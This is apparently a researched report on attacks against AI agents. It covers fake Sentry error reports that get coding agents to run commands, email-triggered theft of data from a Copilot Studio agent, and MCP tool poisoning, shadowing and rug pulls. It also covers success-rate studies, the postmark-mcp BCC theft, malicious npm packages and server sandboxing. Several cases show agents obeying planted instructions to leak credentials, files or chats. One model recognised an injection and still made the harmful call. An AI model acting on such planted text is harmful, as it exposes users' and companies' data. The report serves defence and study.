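Tenet Security, which sells protection for AI agents, describes in *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (June 2026) how an attacker can copy the key from a website and use it to submit a false error to Sentry. The researchers formatted part of the error to look like Sentry's own advice on fixing the problem, and included a command. When a developer asked a coding agent to deal with unresolved errors, the agent fetched the report through Sentry's MCP server and ran the command on the developer's computer.

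The command downloaded a program that Tenet controlled and ran it with the developer's privileges. Once running, such a program could collect cloud access keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories, and send them out without further use of the model. Sentry's server had only returned a report, and the coding agent provided the ability to run commands.

The attack worked on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, three of the most popular coding agents, and succeeded in 85% of Tenet's tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* reports that agents ran the command even when prompted to ignore untrusted data. Tenet counted more than 100 agents that acted on its false errors. Tenet calls this controlled testing, but also reports that agents ran its code at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers.

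Tenet's figure of 2,388 exposed organisations counts those whose published keys would accept a false report. For an attack to work, a developer at one of these organisations must also use an agent that reads Sentry's reports and can run commands, and the figure does not show how many organisations meet that condition. Tenet also overstates the attack's stealth by calling it invisible to every security control. A host that asked the developer before running an unfamiliar command, or a sandbox without access to the developer's credentials, could have interrupted it.

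Tenet informed Sentry on 3 June and published six days later. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix the underlying cause, calling it "technically not defensible". Sentry added a filter that blocks one piece of text used in the demonstration.

Sentry has a point, because a genuine error report can contain almost any text, including commands, and no filter could reliably remove every planted instruction without also damaging useful reports. But Sentry controls how its MCP server presents those reports. It could separate outsiders' text more clearly from its own guidance, which would at least make that guidance harder to imitate. Sentry still can't control whether the coding agent runs a command.

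In August 2026, *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access* (Coker, 2026) covered a later Tenet technique that also tricks agents with fake reports. Tenet estimated that half of Fortune 500 companies were vulnerable to it.

### An agent that starts work when an email arrives

All these attacks required someone at the company to ask a question or open a link, but some agents start without either. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, for example, lets a company build an agent that runs whenever an email reaches a particular inbox. Microsoft had promoted the product with a customer-service agent built by the consulting firm McKinsey. Researchers at the security company Zenity built a simplified replica of that agent and attacked it, so no real customer data was at stake.

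The replica's job was to read customers' emails, look up missing details and forward each request to the right employee. It had a file showing which employee handled which customer, and a connection to Salesforce, a service that stores customer records. In an earlier test, the researchers had persuaded the replica to email them the names of its files and tools. *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes how they used that information.

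They first emailed the agent instructions to put the file's contents in its next message and send it to an outside address. The agent did so within seconds. The file had only about ten rows, but Sharbat estimates that one message could have carried about a hundred. They then requested the Salesforce records in a second email, and the agent returned dozens, as many as fitted into one message. The agent used access that its builder had set up in advance, and no employee was present to notice anything odd.

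Zenity reported the flaw on 21 February 2025. Microsoft issued a fix on 24 April, rated the flaw critical and paid an $8,000 reward. Microsoft did not explain the fix, but Zenity's tests suggested that it relied mainly on classifiers to recognise malicious emails. The emails from the demonstration no longer worked. Sharbat warns that other wordings can still work, because the same request can take too many forms for a classifier to catch them all.

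Sharbat advises companies to specify which addresses may trigger an agent. This suits an internal agent, but a customer-service inbox has to accept emails from strangers. Restricting whom the agent can email would be more practical here. The agent only needed to forward requests to employees, so the company could have given it a fixed list of their addresses. The model might still have followed the planted instructions, but the email software would have blocked it from sending the records outside the company.

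### Why the fixes left the cause in place

The attacks used very different products, but each began in a place that was open to outsiders for a good reason:

| Case | Who could write the text | What the victim did | Whose access the agent used |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Anyone who could email an employee | Asked Copilot a question | The employee's |
| SearchLeak | Anyone who could send an employee a link | Clicked the link | The employee's |
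| GitHub | Anyone with a GitHub account | Asked about open issues | The repository owner's |
| Supabase | Any customer | Asked for recent tickets | An administrative role's |
| Sentry | Anyone who found the site's public key | Asked for errors to be fixed | The developer's |
| Copilot Studio | Anyone who could email the agent | Nothing | The access its builder had set up |

Before companies used agents, text in emails, tickets and documents could do little harm by itself. A strange sentence in an error report might confuse a developer but could not open a file. Companies could therefore let almost anyone write in these places and focus on controlling who could read private data. When an agent reads that text and also has access to private data, permission to write becomes much more powerful than it was when the company granted it.

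Most of the vendors' fixes blocked either particular incoming text or a route for data to leave. Sentry's filter blocked text, as Microsoft's classifiers for Copilot Studio apparently did, while GitHub's check for credentials blocked a route out. After EchoLeak, Microsoft also changed Copilot to strip embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content, according to Reddy and Gujral.

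Blocking one route by which data leaks can work well for that route. Reddy and Gujral judged, without testing it, that a stricter list of allowed image sources would have stopped EchoLeak's zero-click leak, but that labelling outside text as untrusted would not have been enough alone. A fix on the vendor's servers also protects every customer at once. But the model still follows planted instructions, so an attacker only needs another route. Varonis found one through Bing a year after Microsoft had dealt with the Teams route.

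A more thorough remedy would be to keep outside text and private data in separate contexts. Reddy and Gujral suggest that Copilot use only internal sources by default and include outside emails only when the user asks for them. But an employee preparing for a meeting with a supplier may want a summary that draws on both the company's own notes and the supplier's emails, which could contain planted instructions. The company can't keep these sources apart without giving up the summary, so for such tasks it has to control where the result can go.

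## How can the description of a tool take over an agent?

In the invoice scenario, the attacker's instructions were in a tool's description, which reaches the model by a different path from an email or a ticket. The model processes the descriptions of all connected tools before it calls any of them, so a tool's description can steer an agent even if the agent never calls that tool.

A tool description is usually in the agent's context for every request the user makes, whereas the EchoLeak email worked only if Copilot happened to retrieve it. But the attacker has to control a server that the victim connects to. Malicious code on a remote server can't open files on an employee's laptop or read the company's email. The agent often can, and the description gives the attacker a way to direct it.

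### Poisoning, shadowing and rug pulls

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning". In its simplest form, a tool's description contains hidden instructions about using that tool. The researchers wrote a tool that added two numbers and took a note as an extra argument. In the description, they told the model to read two files on the user's computer and copy them into the note. One file listed the user's MCP servers, often with their passwords or tokens, and the other was a private key for logging in to other computers. When a Cursor user asked for a sum, the agent read both files and sent them to the malicious server in its call to the tool, which still added the numbers.

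In shadowing, a tool description from one server changes how the agent uses another server's tool. Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted email server and to a malicious server, which again offered a tool for adding numbers. They wrote in that tool's description that, supposedly for technical reasons, every email had to go to a particular address. When the user asked the agent to email someone else, the agent sent the message to the attacker's address instead. The attacker's tool never ran, and the email server correctly carried out the call it received.

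Disconnecting the malicious server may come too late if the agent has already read its descriptions. Using a formal model of such attacks, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) finds that blocking only the calls to that server does not stop shadowing. The harmful call goes to the trusted server, which the agent can still use.

In a rug pull, the server supplies a harmless description when the user approves the tool and a malicious one later. The operator of a remote server can change the description at any time. The author of a local server can change it through a software update, or program the server to change its description on a later launch. If the new description also shadows a trusted tool, the user's record of the session may show only trusted tools being used.

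The instructions can also stay inactive until a trigger appears in the session. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) gives the example of a tool description that takes effect only when the user types a chosen phrase, such as "thank you". The model then forwards the conversation so far to the attacker. An attacker could instead choose a trigger that indicates valuable data, such as the name of an internal project.

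### The WhatsApp demonstration

Six days after its first disclosure, the company combined a rug pull with shadowing in Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025). The attack went as follows:

1. The user connected an agent to a trusted server for WhatsApp, which could list chats and send messages. The user also connected it to the attacker's server, which offered a tool that returned a fact of the day. The tool's description was harmless, and the user approved it.
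2. The second time the attacker's server started, it supplied a different description. The client did not notify the user.
3. The new description was about the WhatsApp tool. It claimed that messages had to pass through an intermediary's phone number and include the user's recent chats as proof of identity.
4. When the user asked the agent to send a message, the agent called the trusted WhatsApp tool. It entered the attacker's number as the recipient and added the chat history that it had retrieved earlier.

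The user had approved the fact-of-the-day tool, but only with its original description. Approving the WhatsApp tool did not protect the user either. The tool was genuine and worked as described, but the approval allowed the agent to send messages without specifying who should receive them or what they could contain.

Cursor and Claude Desktop also asked the user to confirm each call, which gave the user a chance to stop the theft. But the confirmation box showed a phone number without a name, which is hard to check for someone who relies on a contact list, and the visible part of the message looked normal. An approval screen may not show all the text the model reads, so a user can approve a call without seeing the instruction that caused it.

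Running the attacker's server in a sandbox would not have stopped the attack, because the server's code did no harm. WhatsApp's encryption did not stop it either, because it protects messages from outsiders on their way to the recipient, and here the attacker was the recipient.

On 9 April, Invariant Labs added a version of the attack that needed no malicious server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions, and the agent leaked the user's contacts after listing the chats. The researchers found this slightly harder than putting the instructions in a tool's description, and had to adapt the wording. They suggested that models may give less weight to a tool's results than to its description, but did not test this.

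### A weather server and a bank balance

The WhatsApp attack sent the data out through a trusted tool. In *Trivial Trojans*, Croce and South (2025) showed that an attacker's server can also collect the data itself, even if it has no access to the system that holds the data. They added fewer than 25 lines of code to the example weather server from MCP's official documentation. The new code added a tool that sent data to a free website for receiving test messages. It also added a prompt template, which is a ready-made request that an MCP server can offer for the user to select.

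The template contained a request for weather advice suited to the user's budget, such as whether to take a taxi or public transport. This gave the model an apparent reason to look up a bank balance. One of the researchers had connected Claude Desktop to a personal account at Monzo, a British bank, through a separate server. When the researcher selected the template, the agent found the bank's balance tool, called it, and passed the balance, the user's location and the time to the weather server's tool. The agent carried the data between the two servers, which never communicated with each other.

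The main instructions were in the prompt template and not in a tool description, so this was not tool poisoning in the strict sense. The user had to select the template, and Claude Desktop asked for confirmation before every call, including the one that sent the balance out. The researchers assumed that a typical user would agree, but did not test this on anyone else. The attack also requires the victim to have a banking server with a valid login. Still, the set-up took less than two hours and cost nothing, so the attack requires little skill.

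### How often models follow poisoned descriptions

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, made the first large measurement of how often these attacks work, which a demonstration can't show, though the models they tested are now old. They collected 353 genuine tools from 45 public MCP servers and used language models to help write 1,348 test cases, each pairing an ordinary user request with a poisoned tool. They put the poisoned tool's description in the context beside the server's genuine tools, submitted the request, and recorded which tools the model chose and with what arguments. An attack counted as successful if the model chose a genuine tool to carry out the malicious action.

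Across 20 model settings, attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, 72.8%. The most effective attacks changed an argument in a call the user had requested, such as an email's recipient, and succeeded 46.7% of the time on average. The researchers suggest that models are less likely to detect this change because the call itself matches the request.

Models rarely recognised the attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the planted text. In 18.9% of the failures, the model called the poisoned tool directly. Wang and colleagues did not count these cases as successes, although a real attacker would have received the call.

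The results are also relevant to the idea that models give descriptions more weight than tool results. The researchers took attack texts that an older test had placed in tool results and moved them into descriptions. Against one small model with reasoning mode on, these texts succeeded in 0.1% of cases, compared with 41.8% for texts written as descriptions. A tool result arrives just as the model is deciding what to do next, while a description is one of many in the context from the start. An instruction in a description therefore has little effect unless it specifies when it applies.

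Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) also tested older models in *When the Manual Lies*, but they let the agents act inside a sandbox and checked for effects such as new files or outgoing data. They ran 32 cases five times on each of eight models. Average attack success rates ranged from 72.3% for Qwen3 32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to 99.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Every model still completed the user's own request in more than 90% of runs, so the user would often have had no reason to suspect anything.

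Attacks succeeded more often when they altered the description of a familiar tool (95.2%) than when they added a new tool (82.8%). Liu and colleagues conclude that models trust familiar tools, which would make such alterations, known as rug pulls, especially effective. But the two kinds of attack also used different wording, which could explain the gap.

### Tests on newer models

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested 18 models in July 2026, each in 12 set-ups: 11 software kits for building agents, and OpenAI's programming interface without a kit. Every agent had access to a genuine server with file and web tools, a malicious server, and a folder containing a planted secret. A separate web server recorded anything the agent sent to the attacker's address. Of the 45 attacks, 26 put the attacker's instructions in a tool's description.

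The overall attack success rate was 22.9%, and for the 26 attacks through descriptions it was 27.2%. But the models differed enormously:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Of the 2,113 attacks counted as successful, 255 delivered the secret to the recording server, and another 290 only made the agent read the planted file. In 1,067 cases, the agent called one of the attacker's own tools, which in this test recorded the call but sent nothing on. In a real attack, those calls could have carried data to the attacker, so 255 is a minimum figure for theft.

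The best models also resisted differently from those of 2025. In 530 tests, Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. However, in four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call.

Attack success rates from different tests are not comparable. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had a success rate of 70.9% in MCPTox and 90.0% in the sandbox tests by Liu and colleagues, but only 3.6% in July 2026. The tests used different attacks and software, and possibly different versions of the model. Shaikh and Montaruli also did not measure how well each model handled the same tasks without an attack. A model that often fails to use tools properly would look safe in their test because it would also fail at the attacker's task.

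### Are more capable models easier to fool?

Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were often more susceptible. Their explanation is that the attack takes advantage of a model's skill at following instructions. Their main evidence comes from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which they tested in four sizes, with its reasoning mode on and off:

| Qwen3 model | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
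| 8b | 41.8% | 14.0% |
| 14b | 27.1% | 5.1% |
| 32b | 58.5% | 23.7% |
| 235b | 50.6% | 17.2% |

Reasoning made all four model sizes more susceptible, raising their average rate from 15.0% to 44.5%. The effect of size is much less clear, since the 14b model was safer than the 8b model and the largest model was safer than the 32b one. More capable models were not consistently more susceptible across companies either. Microsoft's small Phi-4 had a rate of 70.2%, while the more capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 34.3%.

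Other evidence supports this explanation. *MCP-ITP* (2026), which introduces a program for generating poisoned tools, also found larger Qwen3 models more susceptible, mainly because they ignored the planted text less often. Liu and colleagues found that attacks on weaker models sometimes failed because the models could not complete all the steps.

The newer results contradict the idea that capability alone makes a model unsafe. In July 2026, Anthropic's newer models did far better than its older ones, with rates below 2% compared with 12.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mistral's rate, however, doubled from Large 2 to Large 3. A model needs some skill to carry out a complicated planted instruction, but whether it does so seems to depend on how its developer trained it. Shaikh and Montaruli consider safety training the most plausible cause of the differences, but did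 not test this directly. They based their attacks on published techniques, so some models may have seen similar attacks in training and may do worse against new ones.

Newer models also resist some kinds of malicious tool better than others. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested tools that web pages offer to agents, comparing GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For attacks that relied on a description's wording, the average success rate fell in three of five cases and stayed level in the other two. Attacks that relied only on a malicious tool being available still succeeded in 94% to 100% of attempts. Training a model to distrust suspicious wording may do little against a tool that looks like the right one for the job.

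### What differs between clients

The same poisoned description can have different effects in different applications. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four attacks on seven MCP clients in November 2025. The first attack used a version of Invariant Labs' tool for adding numbers to try to obtain private files. The other three tried to log the user's activity, create a misleading link, and run a downloaded script.

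| Client | Model | Private files | Activity log | Misleading link | Downloaded script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Blocked | Partial | Blocked | Blocked |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Blocked | Blocked | Partial | Blocked |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partial | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
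| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | Partial | Partial | Blocked | Partial |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeded |
| Cursor | Several (default setting) | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |

The rate of complete success ranged from 0% for five of the clients, including Claude Desktop, to 100% for Cursor. Each client faced only four attacks, and some verdicts are debatable. Cursor and Cline ran the downloaded script when explicitly instructed to, so the poisoned description may not have been the only cause. Claude Code and Gemini CLI blocked the misleading link only because they run in a text terminal, where the researchers found that links could not be created.

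Huang and colleagues argue that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Their results offer some support, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 blocked the attack on private files in Claude Desktop but only partly resisted it in Claude Code. But Cursor used several models, so the effect of the application cannot be separated from that of the model. The researchers also attribute much of Claude Desktop's success to the model's refusals.

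In the July 2026 tests, the choice of model mattered much more than the choice of kit. Attacks had nearly the same overall success rate in nine of the 12 set-ups, between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none of the 12 deliberately checked descriptions for planted instructions. One kit, Pydantic AI, had a lower rate of 16.6% because it rejected any tool with the same name as an existing one. The kit still made a difference for some models. For Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across those nine set-ups.

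The two studies' results may differ partly because Shaikh and Montaruli tested kits, while Huang and colleagues tested finished applications. A kit mostly passes text between the servers and the model. When Shaikh and Montaruli reported the lack of checks to LangChain, its maintainers replied that the library was supposed to pass on the information exactly as the server supplied it. A finished application can add warnings, approval screens and its own instructions to the model. Huang and colleagues found that five of the seven clients did not check descriptions at all and the other two checked them only partly. Cline showed all the arguments of a call prominently, while Claude Desktop required the user to scroll and Cursor hid much of the content.

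Many applications do not ask the user to approve tool calls. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of 41 open-source hosts and kits in *When Neither Side Confirms*. By default, only seven asked for approval before ordinary MCP calls, while 32 had no approval step, including 16 of the 25 finished applications. Cline was among those without one, although Huang and colleagues had seen an approval screen in it a year earlier. The default may have changed, or the two teams may have set Cline up differently, so a company can't assume that a published result applies to its own installation.

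Rug pulls remain a problem even in clients that ask for approval when the user adds a tool. In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) checked whether eight clients and security scanners ask again when an update lets a tool accept new arguments or a wider range of values. They found no evidence that any did, although they could not determine the answer for two. Visual Studio Code, for example, ties approval to the tool's identifier, so the approval still applies after the update. A new argument can matter as much as a new description. For example, an update to the server for Firecrawl, a service that collects web pages, added an argument for a web address to which the tool can send data.

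Such changes are usually harmless. Ameur and colleagues compared successive releases of 39 public servers and counted 2,004 cases in which an existing tool's description or arguments had changed. Servers from outside the MCP project accounted for 1,895 of these, an average of more than eight per update. A client that asked the user to reapprove a tool after every change would flag a rug pull, but the user could easily miss it because the request would look much like the earlier harmless ones.

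## What can a malicious or compromised plug-in do once it is installed?

A poisoned tool description works only if the model follows it, and the best models rarely did in the July 2026 tests. But a plug-in (any component added to an agent, such as an MCP server or a packaged skill) is also a program, and it can steal data itself. The model requests an ordinary action, and the plug-in carries it out and steals data at the same time. Neither a better model nor a filter that looks for prompt injection in the context prevents this, because the attack doesn't need to give the model a malicious instruction.

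### What a server's code can reach

A local server is more dangerous to install than a remote one. It usually runs with the employee's privileges, so unless a sandbox confines it, it can read the employee's documents, source code and stored login keys and send them over the internet. It can do this as soon as it starts, even if the agent never calls one of its tools. Approval screens don't prevent this because they cover only the agent's calls.

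According to the Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". The protocol's maintainers do not regard this as a flaw in MCP. The policy adds that the local transport "is not a sandbox", and that a company running servers with reduced privileges has to enforce those limits itself.

A remote server can't open files on the employee's laptop, but the arguments it receives can reveal a lot over time. Queries to a search server, for example, can show which companies the acquisitions team is looking into. Some remote servers also store credentials for another service, such as a customer database, and a dishonest operator or intruder could use them even when no agent is running.

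A malicious remote server can also exploit the login procedure. Before the employee signs in, the server gives the client the web addresses to contact for authorisation. The Model Context Protocol security guidance warns that a server could supply an address inside the company's network. If the client runs on a rented cloud machine, this could be the internal address that provides the machine's cloud credentials. The client would make the request from behind the firewall, and an error message might return part of the response to the attacker. The guidance therefore recommends that clients refuse private addresses at this stage.

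### The postmark-mcp theft

Companies use Postmark, an email delivery service, to send messages such as invoices and password resets from their software. Postmark kept the code for an official MCP server on GitHub. In September 2025 a developer copied that code and published it as `postmark-mcp` on npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages, and later added a line of code that stole email. Postmark said it had no involvement with the package and had not published its own server on npm before the incident.

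The first fifteen versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added an outside address to the BCC field of every email, the field for recipients whom the other recipients can't see. From then on, a theft went like this:

1. An employee asks the agent to email an invoice to a customer.
2. The model writes a call to the email tool with the customer's address and the text. The call is correct, and an approval screen would show nothing unusual.
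3. The server adds the outside address as a blind copy and passes the email to Postmark's service.
4. The service delivers the email to both addresses, and the server tells the agent that it has sent the message.

In the WhatsApp demonstration, the model entered the attacker's number, so a careful user could have noticed it before approving the call. In the email theft, the extra recipient appeared only after the call had left the host. The tool gave the model no instruction to copy email to a stranger, so the complaint from Koi, the security company that discovered the theft, that AI assistants will follow such instructions does not apply to this case.

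Koi sells software that monitors packages for changes in behaviour, and that software flagged version 1.0.16. When Koi asked the developer for an explanation, the developer didn't reply but deleted the package from npm. This prevented new downloads, but packages already installed kept sending blind copies of emails. Koi and Postmark advised users to remove the package, check their email logs and replace any credentials they had sent by email.

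Koi called the package the first malicious MCP server found in real use. It estimated that the developer was receiving 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. The package had 1,500 downloads a week, and Koi assumed that 20% of those were in active use, giving about 300 organisations, and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Only the download figure is a measurement, and Koi called the result a "guestimate".

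The Hacker News (2025) reported 1,643 downloads of the package in total, so Koi's "1,500 every week" covers nearly all of them. Some downloads probably came from automated systems, and several may have come from the same organisation. Neither Koi nor Postmark named an affected company, so the true number of victims could be far below 300.

The case looks more like impersonation than like a trusted developer going bad, and Postmark also describes it as impersonation. Koi described a tool that had become part of developers' daily work before it became malicious, but The Hacker News dates the upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. Releasing fifteen versions in two days could make a package look well maintained, but could hardly build its reputation.

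### How a malicious plug-in gets in

The way people install MCP servers makes it easy to impersonate one. Many instructions use the command `npx` followed by a package name, which downloads and starts the package in one step. On npm, only the organisation that owns a prefix can publish packages under it, as in `@company/server`. But someone else can often register the same name without the prefix and wait for people to leave it out.

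OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, recorded two packages of this kind in June 2026. *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) covers `mcp-server-postgres`, which imitated the official server for the Postgres database, and *MAL-2026-5485* (2026) covers `mcp-server-supabase`. Both contained a script that npm runs automatically during installation, before any agent connects to the server. The fake Supabase package sent the computer's name, its operating system and the current folder to a fixed address. That address contains the word "canary", which security testers use for a harmless tripwire, so somebody may only have been measuring how many people install the wrong package. A thief could have used the same kind of script to steal login keys.

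Checking the name doesn't help if an attacker takes over the genuine package. In November 2025 OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) flagged three versions of `@postman/postman-mcp-server` as malicious. Postman, a maker of software development tools unrelated to Postmark, had its own prefix on the package. The record refers to reports on Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program that compromised many npm packages. A company that had chosen the official server could have received the malicious code as a routine update. Malicious code can also arrive through a dependency, a package that the server's own code uses. Most servers have dependencies that the person installing the server has never heard of, and everything the server loads runs with the server's rights.

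A malicious server can also take over calls meant for a different server. When two tools in the host's combined list have the same name, the host's software has to decide which server receives the call, because the model gives only the tool's name. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* warns that a malicious server can override a trusted server's tools this way. If both servers offer a tool named `send_email`, the attacker's server might receive the whole message and could then forward it to the intended recipient to avoid suspicion. HashiCorp calls this "tool shadowing", but a name clash needs no persuasive text, unlike the shadowing that Invariant Labs demonstrated. A host can prevent name clashes by rejecting duplicate names, as Pydantic AI did in the July 2026 tests, or by adding the server's name to each tool's name.

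Marketplaces bring many of these problems together. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that researchers submitted a test entry to 11 registries (public directories of MCP servers) and that nine accepted it. According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, the entry was harmless and the nine registries did no security review. The test shows how easily a malicious server could get listed, but not how many people would install it.

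Marketplaces for agent skills carry the same risk. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. An attacker can use a skill's instructions to try to steer the model, and its scripts can act directly if the agent runs them. A reviewer who reads only the instructions may miss what the scripts do.

A registry check on who publishes a server would not have exposed the change in `postmark-mcp`, since Koi found that the developer used a real name and had a profile full of legitimate projects. The remit of the Model Context Protocol project's security group includes ways for a client to confirm a server's identity. This would help against impostors, but a genuine server can still become malicious after an update.

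### The dispute over how MCP starts local servers

In April 2026 OX Security argued that the underlying problem is how MCP starts local servers. The host's configuration contains a command that tells it which program to run, such as a Python program. The official software kits pass that command to the operating system. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* points out that the kits never check whether the command starts an MCP server. If it does something else, the kit still runs it, then reports an error because no server answered.

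This is how the feature should work when an employee writes the command. It becomes dangerous when an application lets someone else write it, and OX found many that did:

- LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, let anyone who could reach its web interface add a local server without logging in. OX found 915 copies exposed to the internet.
- Letta AI, a platform for building agents, offered only remote servers in its menus, but its own computers also accepted a request for a local one. A logged-in user could therefore run commands on them.
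- Flowise, another tool for building agents, had foreseen the danger and permitted only certain programs. OX got one of the permitted programs to run a forbidden command.
- Windsurf, a code editor, let its agent edit the file that lists its MCP servers. A planted instruction could make the agent add an entry, and the editor ran the new command immediately.

OX describes the Windsurf attack as zero-click, although by its own account the victim first copies a prompt from the attacker's website. Other coding tools, including Cursor and Claude Code, required the user to approve something first. OX ran commands on six live platforms and sent developers more than 30 reports. The makers of LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT, among others, fixed the flaw.

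Headlines cited "up to 200,000" vulnerable instances, but OX's summary doesn't include the calculation behind that figure. VentureBeat reported that the researchers had found 7,000 servers on public internet addresses with the local transport active and had extrapolated the rest. The estimate is almost 29 times the observed number, and neither account includes a justification for that factor. Some of the 7,000 may not be vulnerable either, because an application that uses the local transport is open to this attack only if an outsider can influence the command, and a scan for the transport alone doesn't establish that.

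Forkast reports that a July 2026 study detected over 21,000 MCP servers reachable from the internet, 687 of which gave unrestricted access to a command line. Those servers are dangerous for a different reason, and the study would not have counted servers on private networks, so it neither confirms nor refutes OX's total of 200,000. That total is best read as a guess about how widely people use the design. OX has much stronger evidence for the individual products.

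OX asked Anthropic to change the official kits so that developers would have to define the permitted commands in advance, or at least set an option with "unsafe" in its name before the kit would run arbitrary ones. Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected", the only word VentureBeat could attribute to it directly. According to OX, Anthropic also said that the design is a secure default and that developers are responsible for checking the input. Nine days after OX first contacted it in January, Anthropic added a warning to its security documentation to use such connections with caution, which OX said "didn't fix anything".

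VentureBeat set out the technical case for leaving the design alone. The local transport exists to start programs, and anyone who can edit the configuration is meant to choose which ones. A restriction would either stop legitimate servers from starting or move the problem into whatever program the kit still allowed. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* records that several other developers took a similar view. LangChain said application authors were responsible for the checking, the makers of the FastMCP kit denied that there was a vulnerability, and Cursor pointed out that the user has to accept a change to the configuration file.

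Carter Rees, a technology executive, objected in an interview with VentureBeat that when so many independent products contain the same mistake, the developers are no longer solely to blame. That is a fair argument for safer defaults. The option OX proposed would be easy to add and would warn developers as they wrote the risky code. A list of permitted programs looks weaker, because OX bypassed the one in Flowise. A list that also specified the exact arguments each program could take would be harder to bypass, but it would suit fewer applications.

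Still, OX's title goes further than its evidence. Smimite, who audited an MCP server in response, considered the finding narrower than the headline suggests, since it concerns untrusted input that reaches the launch command. None of the proposed changes would have stopped `postmark-mcp`, because its users chose to run it and the launch command was the one they intended.

### Confining a server

If a company can't be sure what a server's code will do, it can restrict what the server can reach. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) adapts the permission system of Android phones to do this. Each server gets a manifest, a file that lists the resources it needs, such as particular files, network connections or secrets. A separate program then runs the server, without changing its code, and blocks access to everything else.

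The researchers generated the manifests automatically from source code because writing one for every server by hand would be slow. They collected the 296 most popular MCP servers and sent 96 of the generated manifests to the servers' developers for review. Those who replied confirmed that the manifest format could express every permission their servers needed, and they judged 80.9% of the manifests correct without changes. An incorrect manifest either breaks the server by being too strict or leaves it with access it doesn't need.

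These results come from developers who presumably meant no harm. If a server were malicious, a manifest generated from its code might list the attacker's address among the server's required connections. Someone independent of the author would have to notice that the address doesn't belong there.

The researchers also ran several malicious servers with and without the restrictions. AgentBound blocked most of the threats, including attempts to access system resources and send data out. It added an average of 0.6 milliseconds, which a user would not notice beside the time a model takes to answer.

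In one of their examples, a server for Google Maps replaces Google's address with an attacker's when the agent looks up a place. The code assembles the false address from number codes, so a reviewer who skims it or searches for suspicious addresses could easily miss the change. If the server's manifest allowed connections only to Google, the request would fail however well the address was hidden.

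The `postmark-mcp` theft would be much harder to stop this way. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that access control cannot prevent a server from misusing permissions it legitimately holds. The server has to contact Postmark's service to send email, and the blind copy went out in the same request as the genuine email. A sandbox would have kept the server away from the employee's files but let the stolen messages through. To catch them, a company would need a check outside the server that compares the recipients of each outgoing email with those the agent specified.

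## How can another program take over the agent's connections?

A program outside the agent can steal company data even if the company has vetted every plug-in. An agent relies on several programs that exchange messages, such as the host, its MCP servers, a sandbox for running commands and sometimes a browser extension. They communicate over inter-process channels, including standard input and output, local sockets and HTTP connections. A program that gets into one of these channels can impersonate the program that should be at the other end.

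An attacker who poses as a tool can return false results, which enter the model's context and can work as prompt injection. If the attacker poses as the agent instead, they can send commands straight to the tools, and the model may never process them. Both attacks depend on who is allowed to connect to the channel and how the receiving program checks the sender.

### False output in OpenAI's Codex

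Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs commands on the developer's computer, for example to test code. On Windows, it runs them in a sandbox. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that OpenAI wanted to use the Windows firewall to block the commands' internet access. The firewall couldn't single out these commands while they ran under the developer's account, so Codex runs them under a separate Windows account. A small program called the runner, which also uses that account, starts each command.

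Codex then used named pipes to return the output to its main program, which runs as the developer. A named pipe is a channel that Windows lists by name, so another program can find and open it. For each command, the main program created three pipes, for input, output and error messages. It read whatever arrived in the output pipe and passed it to the model as the command's result.

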